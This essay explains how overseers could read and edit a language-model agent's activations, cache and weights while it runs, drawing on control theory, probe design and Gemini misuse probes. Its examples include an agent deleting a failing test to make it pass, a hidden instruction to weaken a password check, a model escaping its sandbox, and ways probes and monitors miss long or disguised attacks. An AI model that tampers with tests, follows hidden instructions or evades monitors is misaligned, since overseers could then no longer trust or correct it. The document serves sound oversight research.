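# Reading and changing the internal state of AI agents while they run: purpose, risks and limits

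## How a language model agent runs, and what inside it can be read or changed

A language model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and turns the model's output into actions, such as running code, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. The people responsible for an agent (the company that serves the model, the developer who builds a product on it, and the user who sets the task) mostly monitor it through the text it produces and the actions it takes. But the model also computes a great many numbers to produce each word, and software can read or overwrite those numbers while the agent runs. Some engineers and safety researchers propose using this access for oversight, by reporting live signals from inside the model and letting an overseer change its internal state before the task ends.

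Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test called `test_parse_date`. The program on the developer's machine is Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works. The model is gpt-oss-120b, whose dimensions appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It is no longer a strong model, but it has open weights, which means anyone can download them. The weights are the 116.8 billion numbers, fixed by training, that determine what the model computes from a given input. The two can work together because Codex can send its requests to any server that implements OpenAI's Responses API (an API is an interface through which one program calls another), and gpt-oss-120b is compatible with that interface.

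### The text that goes in

Codex is a harness, the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists several functions of a harness, including running the agent loop, using a sandbox to limit what commands can access, requiring human approval at certain points, managing permissions, keeping logs, and rationing the limited text the model can take in at once.

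Here the agent starts by assembling a prompt. The developer's sentence comes last, after a system message, definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a message that describes the sandbox and when to ask permission, and a note of the working directory. Bolin explains that when OpenAI's own server handles the request, the server writes the system message and sets the order of the first three items, while the client supplies the tools and the instructions.

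Whoever controls these texts can influence the agent without knowing anything about its internals. Permissions work differently. The message about the sandbox only informs the model; the sandbox itself blocks a forbidden command whatever the model outputs. (In Codex it covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools that users plug in from elsewhere have to bring their own guardrails.)

The server then splits the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 entries.

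### What the model computes

For each token the model looks up a list of 2,880 numbers and passes it through 36 layers, one after another. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that at the word "fails" the model can draw on the name of the test. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. (In this model the block holds 128 "experts", of which a router picks four per token, so only about 5.1 billion of the weights take part in processing any one token.) Neither part replaces the list it receives. Each adds its result to it, or, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

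$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list for one token after layer $\ell$. Such a list is called an activation, and the running sum that the layers add to is called the residual stream.

The residual stream is the natural place to read or change internal state because of how the model is structured. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that, in the standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. If layer 30 uses something that layer 10 worked out, that information has to pass through the residual stream. This doesn't reveal what the numbers in the stream mean, because they are unlabeled and every component's contribution is added into the same sum.

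After the last layer, the model converts the activation of the most recent token into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

LN rescales the list, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into 201,088 scores (called logits), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The server picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the layers again to get the next token. For each token in a text log, the layers produce 36 × 2,880, or about 104,000, residual-stream numbers that the log omits. Most of them are presumably useless to an overseer.

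Both the scale and the layout vary between models. The open-weight V4 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek replace the plain sum with a residual stream four lists wide, and matrices that depend on the input mix the four lists from layer to layer (DeepSeek, 2026). The larger model, V4-Pro, has 61 layers with four lists of 7,168 numbers at each, or about 1.75 million residual-stream numbers per token. A tool for reading gpt-oss-120b would have to be rebuilt to work on V4-Pro.

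### What the server keeps

At each new token, attention uses two short lists of numbers, one of keys and one of values, from each earlier token at each layer. Servers store these lists to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The stored lists are the cached state, usually called the KV cache. In gpt-oss-120b, the cache holds 1,024 numbers per token at each layer. Only the chosen tokens and this cache carry information from one token to the next.

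A server can keep the cache after a request ends. Codex starts each new prompt with the whole of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier work. Bolin notes that this makes the computation needed to run the model grow linearly with the length of the conversation rather than quadratically. DeepSeek stores cached state on disk in compressed form. Some layers of V4 merge the entries for every 4 tokens into one, and others merge the entries for every 128.

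Caching complicates both reading and editing activations. The server does not recompute the residual stream for text it has cached. A monitor that needs the activations from when the agent first opened the test file must therefore capture them then, or someone must run the text through the model again. Caching can also prolong the effect of an edit. If someone alters activations while the model processes a token, the keys and values in later layers change too, and subsequent tokens keep using them after the edit has ended.

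### From text to action

A model like this one usually begins by writing a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. Here the model might write that the test expects a four-digit year and that the date parser needs checking. gpt-oss-120b labels this text as part of an "analysis" channel and has separate channels for tool calls and for answers to the user. The model generates the chain of thought token by token, like the rest of its output, so a log can store it, but the text is not a record of the model's activations.

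The model then produces a tool call, which is a structured request, such as one to display the file `dates.py`. The model cannot run anything itself, so Codex carries out the request if the permissions allow it, appends the file's contents to the prompt, and queries the model again. The second query may produce a call to change the parser, and the third a call to run the test. The loop continues until the model produces a message for the user with no tool call. According to Bolin, one user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls. If the conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. When OpenAI's servers produce that substitute, part of it is an encrypted item that the developer cannot read.

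The harness can record prompts, tool calls, results, errors and timings in an event trace. It can also stop the loop at a preset limit on steps, time or cost, or when a person intervenes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people oversee Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may well be. But with fewer manual approvals, more depends on the user noticing in time that something is wrong.

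### Who can reach what

Even for the same job, what a developer can read or change depends on where the model runs. The table compares a developer who pays for a model through a company's API with one who runs open weights on their own machines.

| Point of access | What someone can do there | Customer of an API | Operator of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and instructions | Read the text, add to it, rewrite it | Yes, except the provider's system message | Yes |
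| Chain of thought | Read the reasoning text | Often only a summary | Yes, in full |
| Tool calls and results | Read, block or alter them | Yes, for tools the customer runs | Yes |
| Permissions and stop command | Narrow what the agent may do; end the run | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | See how likely each alternative was; change how the server picks | Only as far as the provider allows | Yes |
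| Activations | Compute signals from them; add to or overwrite them | No, unless the provider builds an interface for it | Yes |
| Cached state | Read, edit or delete it | No direct access | Yes |
| Weights | Inspect them; change the model's behaviour in every later run | No, though some providers sell further training as a service | Yes |

Even the rows about text slightly overstate the access that API customers have. In Bolin's account of Codex with OpenAI's server, the client receives a summary of the chain of thought and an encrypted version that it must send back with the next request and that only the server can decrypt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June 2026 Codex has also encrypted the instructions that a main agent passes to its subagents. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, developers now find an unreadable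 string in the session history instead of the task description. OpenAI has not explained the change. It may want to prevent rivals from training on the text or to protect customers' privacy, but these are guesses.

When a model is served through an API, the provider holds the activations, the cache and the weights, but the customer runs the tools and knows which requests belong to one job. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions of agent activity. The provider could therefore compute a signal from the activations but may not know what the agent is doing at the time, while the customer has that context but cannot compute the signal. With open weights, one party can have both the context and the activations, but releasing the weights also carries risks. OpenAI warns in its model card that determined attackers could retrain the released weights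 to get past the model's refusals, and that it could not revoke access.

### The design goal

The proposal is that, while the agent is still fixing the test, its overseer should receive signals computed from the model's activations (internal telemetry) alongside the event trace. The overseer should also be able to change the running model's activations or weights (a runtime edit), as well as its instructions and permissions. The interface that offers both is a control surface. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, might flag a pattern associated with cheating just as the agent prepares to delete the failing test. The overseer's software could then halt the run, or let it continue with an added steering vector, which is a direction in activation space that shifts behaviour.

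The practical reason is that agents now act for longer, and faster, than people can read their logs. Most jobs are still short: the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one turn in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may act on their own for "hours, days, or even weeks", and by mid-August OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays in its research organisation for every workday of its human staff. (That is total running time, as Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out, and not the output of three extra researchers.)

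Software can monitor and correct an agent during a run without access to the model's internals. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) proposes a software layer that follows an agent across many steps and intervenes by changing its context, memory or control flow. The layer is meant to avoid relying on model-specific internals so that it works with every provider. OpenAI built a similar monitor after a long-running model got around its sandbox in internal use. It reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user. *Agent System Operations* (2026) instead proposes collecting hidden-layer representations and logits from running agents, as finer evidence of abnormal behaviour that starts within the model. This adds evidence that the agent's text does not provide, but it loses the portability Cruz wanted, because the signals depend on one particular model and on the cooperation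 of whoever holds its weights.

The methods come from interpretability research, which studies how a model's internals produce its behaviour, often in far easier conditions. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) is a typical offline study. It ran written excerpts through Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, one pass per excerpt, while hooks (small pieces of code attached to the layers) recorded the input embeddings and the residual stream after each of the 62 layers. The study used the version of the model from before instruction training, because later safety training might have distorted how it represents symptoms. No user was waiting for an answer, no tool call depended on the result, and any excerpt could be run again. Telemetry for the coding agent, by contrast, has to come from the fully trained model doing the job, as fast as the server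 produces tokens, and it has to arrive before Codex executes the command it concerns.

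## What observability and controllability mean for a language model

Engineers who run a power grid or design an autopilot have to know whether they can work out the system's internal state from their instruments and whether their controls can bring it to the state they want. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, calls these properties observability and controllability. A system is observable if its outputs over some finite time determine its internal state. It is controllable if some sequence of inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. Rudolf Kalman introduced these definitions in 1960. Researchers have since applied them to language models, and the results depend a good deal on who is observing and what they count as the state.

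### The rank tests and a two-coordinate example

For a linear system there is a simple test of each property. Such a system changes from one step to the next according to

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k$$

where $x$ is the state (a list of $n$ numbers), $u$ is the operator's input and $y$ is the sensor reading. The matrix $A$ determines how the state evolves by itself, $B$ where the inputs enter, and $C$ what the sensor picks up. Without any input, the successive readings are $Cx_0$, $CAx_0$, $CA^2x_0$ and so on, so finding the starting state means solving a set of linear equations. After $n$ readings, further ones add nothing new, because every higher power of $A$ is a combination of the earlier ones. The same reasoning applies to inputs, which can only push the state along the columns of $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based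 Language Model*, state the two tests in terms of these matrices:

$$\mathcal{O}=\begin{bmatrix}C\\CA\\ \vdots\\CA^{n-1}\end{bmatrix},\qquad \mathcal{C}=\begin{bmatrix}B & AB & \cdots & A^{n-1}B\end{bmatrix}$$

The system is observable if $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$, meaning $n$ independent rows, and controllable if $\mathcal{C}$ has rank $n$.

Take a state with two coordinates, and let

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix},\quad C=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix},\quad B=\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

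$$\mathcal{O}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0.9&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \mathcal{C}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

Both matrices have rank 1, so the system fails both tests. The observer sees only the first coordinate, and the operator can move only the second. The readings are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on whether the state starts at (10, 4) or (10, −200). Gilbert (1963) makes the general point that no measurement of such a system's available outputs can detect all of its behaviour.

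Experimenting from outside doesn't help either. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) proved that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both observable and controllable. In this example, no part is both. Someone who tried every possible input and watched the sensor would conclude that the inputs do nothing, even though each one moved the second coordinate.

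The operator can still bring the second coordinate close to a chosen value without seeing it. Suppose they want it at 7. They can apply an input of 3.5 at every step. Because the coordinate halves each time before the input is added, the effect of its starting value fades, and after ten steps the error is less than a thousandth of its original size. Knowing the equation the coordinate follows is nearly as good here as having a sensor, but nobody has an equation like that for what a language model will do over a long task.

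A small change to the sensor makes the system observable. With $C=[1\;\;1]$ the sensor reports only the sum of the coordinates, but because they shrink at different rates, two readings are enough: 14 followed by 11 can only have come from (10, 4). With $C=[1\;\;0.001]$ the system also passes the test, but an error of 0.01 in the second reading throws off the estimate of the second coordinate by 25. So a system can be observable on paper and hopeless in practice. (Control theorists have a graded version of the test for this reason. It measures how strongly each direction of the state appears in the output.)

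### Choosing the state

Neither rank test applies to gpt-oss-120b, the model in the coding example, because its layers are not linear. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) lists other ways language models differ from the systems that control theorists usually study. Tokens are discrete, and the state grows by one token at every step. Each new token comes either from the user or from the model, whereas in most controlled systems the input and the internal dynamics act at the same time.

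The definitions still work, since they need only a state, inputs and outputs, but someone has to choose what these are. Bhargava and colleagues take the state to be all the text so far. A 2026 survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, *When control meets large language models*, describes an alternative in which the activations are the state, the input tokens are the inputs, and the token probabilities are the output. A model can be observable under one choice and not the other, so the claim that language models are observable means little unless it specifies the state, inputs and outputs.

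Mamba and related models are closer to Kalman's equations. They carry a state of fixed size from token to token and update it in the form shown above, but their matrices change with every token, so the rank tests for fixed matrices don't settle whether these models are observable or controllable. Mabrok and Zafari instead computed a score for how strongly each token can influence later states and outputs. In three Mamba models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, recent tokens had the most influence, and influence was concentrated in the middle and later layers. The score can't be computed for gpt-oss-120b, which is a transformer and has no such matrices.

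### What a user can infer from the text

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a user can tell what is happening inside a model by reading its output. The word "feelings" is partly a joke about a dictionary definition, and the paper doesn't claim that models are sentient. It treats the model's input as a sliding window of the most recent tokens.

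A language model is observable if none of its text is hidden from the user. Every token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so someone who has read the last $t$ tokens of output knows the last $t$ entries of the context window. They know the whole window once the output has filled it, or from the start if they also saw the prompt. The tokens and the weights determine the activations, so only one course of internal events is compatible with what the user saw.

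This result shows only that the text determines the activations, given the weights. An API customer cannot compute those activations, and someone who can compute them still has to interpret them. The result also depends on the model feeding words back to itself. Liu and colleagues prove that if models may feed back arbitrary vectors instead, some have states that no observer can recover from the output. This matters if newer models come to do less of their reasoning in readable text.

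A hidden system prompt is enough to break the result. Let $p$ be the prompt the user can see and $u_{1:\tau}$ the first $\tau$ tokens of output. The set of indistinguishable state trajectories is

$$\mathcal{I}(u_{1:\tau}\mid p)=\{\,y_{1:\tau}\in\mathcal{R}(p,\tau)\;:\;\pi(y_{1:\tau})=u_{1:\tau}\,\}$$

Here $y_{1:\tau}$ is a sequence of internal events, $\mathcal{R}(p,\tau)$ contains every such sequence that some hidden prompt could produce, and $\pi$ is the rule that turns internal numbers into tokens. The set contains every sequence of internal events that could have occurred while the model wrote exactly this text. The model is observable for that prompt if the set has only one member.

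Liu and colleagues measured the size of this set in two small models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They gave each model 100 different single-token hidden prompts, combined them with ordinary sentences as the visible prompt, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group with identical output made up about 35% of the possible trajectories in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompt was a vector that matched no word in the vocabulary, the figures were 70% and 15%.

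A user who can choose the visible prompt can tell more hidden prompts apart. Liu and colleagues optimised a visible prompt to make the outputs differ. On GPT-2, with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, this shrank the largest group that the user couldn't tell apart to 1%, or about ten tokens. But the optimised prompt was a vector rather than text that someone could type.

I would not read much into the exact percentages.

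Both models are old and small, and real system prompts are far longer than one token. In these tests the model also always picked its most likely token, whereas deployed models usually sample at random. The more durable findings are that such groups exist and that, as Liu and colleagues found, hidden prompts correspond to indistinguishable trajectories. Whoever writes the hidden prompt chooses among trajectories that look the same to the user, much as the operator in the example moves a coordinate that the observer can't see. Liu and colleagues also built hidden prompts that made the output match that of a harmless prompt for a while and then turn harmful.

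API customers normally cannot see some of the model's text, such as the provider's system message and the encrypted reasoning in Codex.

### What a short prompt can reach

Bhargava and colleagues study controllability by asking which outputs a prompt can produce. An output is reachable from a fixed text if adding some prompt to that text makes the model produce it. To measure this, they limit the prompt to $k$ tokens and test the model on a dataset of fixed texts and target outputs. The model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on that dataset if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets are unreachable.

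One study took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. The study tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the text | Over 97%, in all three models |
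| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | At least 85%, in all three models |
| A token from anywhere in the model's likelihood ranking | 46%, in Falcon-7b |

Prompts of four tokens or fewer turned some of the model's least likely tokens into its most likely ones. These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no such prompt exists.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit from the other direction, for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each token is a mixture of what the prompt contributes and what the fixed text contributes. If the fixed text pulls too far away from the target, a short prompt can't cancel the pull. The target is out of reach if, for any token $i$ of the fixed text,

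$$\lVert Y^{\max,i}_{x,\perp}\rVert > k\,\gamma_i$$

The left side is the part of the layer's output, computed from the fixed text alone, that is perpendicular to the target. The $\gamma_i$ on the right depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum allowed size of a prompt token's vector. The limit loosens in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts can reach more targets. The proof doesn't cover a whole model with its feed-forward blocks and residual stream.

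These results concern only one output token. An agent that fixes a test may produce thousands of tokens, with tool results in between, and Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs to future work. They found their prompts by trying candidates on the model and keeping those that worked. This is good evidence that prompts can strongly influence the next token, but it doesn't give an overseer a way to predict what a given sentence will do to an agent before trying it.

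### Prompts, activations and weights as inputs

An operator with open weights has more to work with than prompts. Nosrati and colleagues compare three kinds of intervention in control terms. A prompt is an open-loop input: the operator sends it without measuring the state first, and its effect is temporary. A weight edit changes the system itself and lasts until someone reverses it. A good weight edit has to correct the target case, carry over to related cases and leave everything else alone, and the last of these is hard to check because "everything else" has no end. An activation edit adds a vector to the state during the run:

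$$\hat a^{(i)}=a^{(i)}+\lambda v^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the activation at layer $i$, $v^{(i)}$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is its strength.

In engineering, feedback means that the size of the correction depends on a measurement, as with a thermostat. The survey uses the term "state feedback" loosely when it applies it to steering, because a method with a fixed-strength steering vector adds the same vector regardless of the model's state. One method in the survey, linear semantic control (LiSeCo), does use feedback. It trains a probe to score the activations for some attribute and defines a safe range for the score. Whenever the score leaves that range, LiSeCo adds the smallest vector that brings it back.

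LiSeCo's proof covers the probe's score, not the safety of the text, which depends on whether the probe measures the right thing. Nosrati and colleagues note that the method needs labeled training data that represents real use. They conclude that most steering methods lack formal guarantees, that safety over long runs is unresolved, and that there is no settled way to decide when to intervene and how strongly. How well such edits work in practice has to be tested by experiment.

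### Access to a state and understanding of it

Someone who runs a language model on their own machines can record and overwrite every activation. In Kalman's terms, the sensor matrix $C$ and the input matrix $B$ are both the identity. If the model were linear, it would therefore pass the rank tests for both observability and controllability.

Being able to read and set every value in the model's internal state doesn't help the overseer much. For gpt-oss-120b, a full recording of the residual stream over a 10,000-token job contains about a billion numbers, none with a label such as "the agent expects this fix to fail". The operator can set any of them to any value, but doesn't know which value would make the agent more careful. The overseer may still lack an account of what a given state means and a way to predict what a change to it will do.

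*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines observability and controllability for robot models that take in images and instructions and output movements. A feature here is a measurable property of what the robot does, such as how it grips an object. The feature is observable at a layer if a single function $f$ gives its correct value from that layer's activations for every input in a chosen collection. It is controllable to a target range if a single function $g$ changes the activations so that the behaviour ends up in that range for every input in the collection.

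The words "single" and "every" make these definitions demanding. An overseer can easily find some pattern in the activations of one run that went wrong, but needs a rule that also holds on the next run. The complexity of $f$ must also be limited. Given the full activations, an unrestricted $f$ could carry out the rest of the model's computation and report the result, and we would learn nothing from it. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore consider only linear functions. They treat both properties as matters of degree because neither holds exactly in practice.

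They also point out that a feature need not be observable or controllable at every moment. Early in a run, the activations may not yet reveal which grip the robot will use, and once it has gripped the object, no later edit can undo the choice. Similarly, when the coding agent first opens the file, its activations may not yet contain a plan to delete the test, and after the deletion, editing the activations won't bring the file back.

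Their controller is a useful illustration of how far a formal guarantee goes. The observer reads a feature as $\hat\xi=W^\top x+b$, where $x$ is the average activation over all tokens at the layer. If the reading exceeds the maximum $\xi_{\max}$, the controller adds

$$u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

Since $W^\top W=\lVert W\rVert^2$, the new reading is exactly $\xi_{\max}$. This follows from algebra alone and would hold even for a probe trained on random labels, so experiments are needed to show whether the robot then moves as intended. In the paper's experiments with the robot model π0.5, in simulation and on hardware, the robot kept to the set constraints more often and still did its tasks, and the method added only about 1% to the computation.

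Robots are an easier case, though, because researchers can check the reading against the arm's exact position in a simulator. No instrument gives the true value for properties such as "intends to mislead the user", so researchers have to decide for themselves which examples count.

### Two agents with the same log

Suppose two copies of the coding agent, with the same weights and the same visible prompt, fix `test_parse_date`. One has an ordinary system message. The other's has an extra line, hidden from the developer, that tells it to weaken the password check if a later task involves the login code. The date parser has nothing to do with logins, and the two agents produce the same text and tool calls, token for token. Which kinds of access would let an overseer tell them apart?

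A monitor that reads only the developer's log receives the same input from both runs, so it must give the same verdict on both, however sophisticated it is. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the two runs belong to the same indistinguishable set.

The provider can do this by reading the two system messages, without any interpretability research. When a hidden instruction is a piece of text, disclosing the text is easier and more reliable than inferring it from activations, which weakens the case for using internal telemetry to find such instructions.

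The case is harder when someone has trained the extra instruction into the weights or supplied it as vectors that match no words. Even a complete log of every prompt and output would then be the same for both agents, so an overseer would have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

The overseer would probably find a difference between the two agents' activations, because attention can draw on the extra instruction in one agent's context at every later token. But the activations would also differ if one system message merely contained another date, so the overseer can't conclude from a difference alone that one agent has a harmful instruction. For that they need a function from activations to the property they care about, and it has to work while the instruction is dormant. It may not work then, because the model could carry the instruction in its cached state and make little use of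 it until the login code comes up. In real use, there is also only one agent, with no clean copy for comparison.

Control has the same difficulty. If the instruction is in the system message and the positions line up, the operator could copy the clean agent's entire cached state into the other agent, and the two would then compute exactly the same things. This gives the operator complete control without any understanding of the state, but it requires a clean agent, which the operator could have used instead. To remove the instruction and keep everything else the agent has worked out, the operator would have to know where the instruction is in the state and what else depends on it.

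### Event traces, chain of thought and internal telemetry

Software engineers use "observability" more loosely than Kalman did, to mean how well they can follow a running program through its logs. Many products for agents offer observability in this looser sense, and it is easy to mistake them for tools that show a model's internal state.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging tool for agents. The tool records the agent's method calls with their arguments, results and timings, and its traffic with websites, databases and files. It can export these records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting such data from software. Each operation is recorded as a span, and a shared trace ID links the spans that belong to one job. The tool also has what the paper calls a cognitive surface, meant to capture the agent's "internal deliberations". This consists of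 prompts, completions, confidence estimates and any reasoning text that the tool can extract from the output. The tool collects all of this from outside the model, and the logs contain no activations. The paper describes the design but doesn't test how often the logs would reveal a problem.

Event traces are still the best evidence of what an agent did. If the agent deleted the test, the trace contains the command and its result, so there is no need to estimate the probability that it happened. Presenting traces better also helps. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for "observing and steering" agents, which here means reading transcripts and sending messages. In a study with eight people, participants answered questions about an agent's run in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds in an existing dashboard, and got 93% right instead of 80%. The study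 is very small, but it suggests that some of what overseers miss is already in the logs.

Such tools can also offer control. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) presents a platform that records token counts, delays and tool calls, and compares the tools an agent planned to use with those it used. An operator can stop, pause or resume the agent remotely, or revoke its access. The agent's software regularly checks a channel for these commands and carries them out. Toruk acknowledges that the operator can't control an agent that is cut off from this channel. A switch on the server that runs the model wouldn't have this weakness.

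A stop switch gives the operator only crude control, since it can bring the agent to just one state, but the operator knows exactly what that state is. An activation edit can put the model into a vast number of states, and the operator can predict the consequences of few of them.

Chain of thought lies between the event trace and the activations. It is output, but it is also part of the state, because it can affect what the model computes next. Reading it therefore reveals things that the agent's actions alone do not. For example, the agent may state that it plans to delete the test before it issues the command to do so. However, the model may leave out some of what influences it, and the text can affect later computation in ways that its plain meaning doesn't suggest.

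The table sets out what each record can contribute on some questions about the coding agent.

| Question | Event trace | Chain of thought | Internal telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent delete the test? | Yes, from the command and its result | Only if the model wrote about it, and it may be wrong | No direct evidence |
| What reason did it give? | Only if the trace includes the reasoning text | Yes | No |
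| Did something influence it that it never wrote down? | Rarely, and only by inference | No | Possibly, if someone has built and tested a readout for it |
| Does it have an instruction that hasn't yet affected its behaviour? | Only if the instruction is in the logged text | Only if the model mentions it | Possibly, but the instruction may leave no readable sign until it matters |

The last two rows are the only ones where internal telemetry could have an advantage. That advantage depends on having a function that turns activations into an answer and still works on inputs that nobody tried when building it. The simplest candidate is the kind of linear function that Buurmeijer and colleagues used on robots, trained on examples that people have labeled.

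## Probes that watch for a chosen signal

Companies already run probes on chatbot traffic to catch users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons, and they have tested those systems at scale. The evidence on whether probes can catch an agent's own misconduct is newer and conflicting.

### Building a probe

Suppose the coding agent's overseer wants a probe for tampering with tests. They collect steps in which an agent deleted or weakened a test to make it pass, and label these 1. Steps in which an agent repaired the code get the label 0. They run every example through gpt-oss-120b and save one activation from each, for instance the one at layer 20 for the last token before the tool call. Each example is now a list $x$ of 2,880 numbers with a label $y$. The probe gives it a score between 0 and 1:

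$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$w$ is a list of 2,880 weights and $b$ is a single number. The sum $w\cdot x+b$ is the logit, which $\sigma$ converts to a score between 0 and 1. For example, in a two-dimensional case with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$, the activation $(1.5,\,0.5)$ has a logit of $3-0.5-1=1.5$ and a score of 0.82.

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, and nothing in the model itself, to minimise the cross-entropy over the examples:

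$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. A tampering step that scores 0.01 adds 4.6, while one that scores 0.4 adds 0.9. Finally, the overseer chooses a threshold, and the probe flags any step that scores above it.

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and its score depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies. Training can produce any direction that separates the two sets of examples. If the tampering steps all came from Python projects and the honest ones from Java projects, the probe could classify its training data perfectly just by distinguishing Python from Java. Testing it on more examples from the same collection wouldn't reveal the mistake.

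### Detection rate and false positive rate

The detection rate is the share of real cases that a monitor flags; the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Say the overseer tries the probe on 200 tampering steps and 10,000 harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags 180 of the tampering steps and 300 of the harmless ones, so the detection rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 3%. At a threshold of 0.9 it flags 140 and 50, and the rates fall to 70% and 0.5%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate that goes with it. (Neither gives the share of alarms that are real, which also depends on how common tampering is.)

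Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe scores harmless cases higher than real ones more often than not.

### From one score per token to one decision

A probe can score every token, but the overseer needs one decision about a whole prompt or step. How the scores are combined matters because the bad part of a long text can be very short.

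Take a probe that gives ordinary tokens a logit of −2 and the tokens of a harmful passage a logit of 4, and flags a text if the combined logit is above 0. The simplest way to combine them is to average. Attention weighting instead uses a second learned direction $q$ to decide how much each token counts:

$$f=\frac{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot x_j}\,(v\cdot x_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot x_j}}$$

where $v\cdot x_j$ is the logit of token $j$. Suppose $q\cdot x_j$ is 3 for the tokens of the harmful passage and 0 for the others, so that each harmful token counts about 20 times as much as an ordinary one. With rolling means, the software averages every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. It could also just keep the highest single token.

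| Text | Average | Attention weighting | Highest rolling mean | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, 10 of them harmful | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 tokens, 10 of them harmful | −1.9 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one with a stray logit of 9 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −0.9 | 9.0 |

In the short text every method works, so a team that tested only on short texts would see little reason to prefer one. In the long text the average drowns the harmful passage in ordinary tokens. Attention weighting holds out for longer but fails too, because 990 ordinary tokens outweigh ten that count 20 times as much. The highest single token catches the passage and also raises a false alarm on the harmless text. (The stray token has an attention score of 3 in this example, as if it looked harmful to that part of the probe as well.)

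A rolling mean classifies all three texts correctly, but a longer harmless text is still more likely to cause a false alarm because it contains more runs of ten tokens, any of which could score above the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The same pattern appears in real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that read the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because a request to attack a system can look very much like a request to defend one.

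The researchers made the test data differ from the training data in ways that matter in production. They trained the probes on short attack prompts, conversations that turned malicious over several turns, ordinary harmless traffic, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They set thresholds using only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. The test added kinds of prompts not used in either earlier stage, including attacks placed in very long prompts, harmless long prompts (over 900,000 tokens on average), and attacks disguised by known methods. No prompt appeared in more than one stage. The ordinary traffic used for training and testing came from two different Google products.

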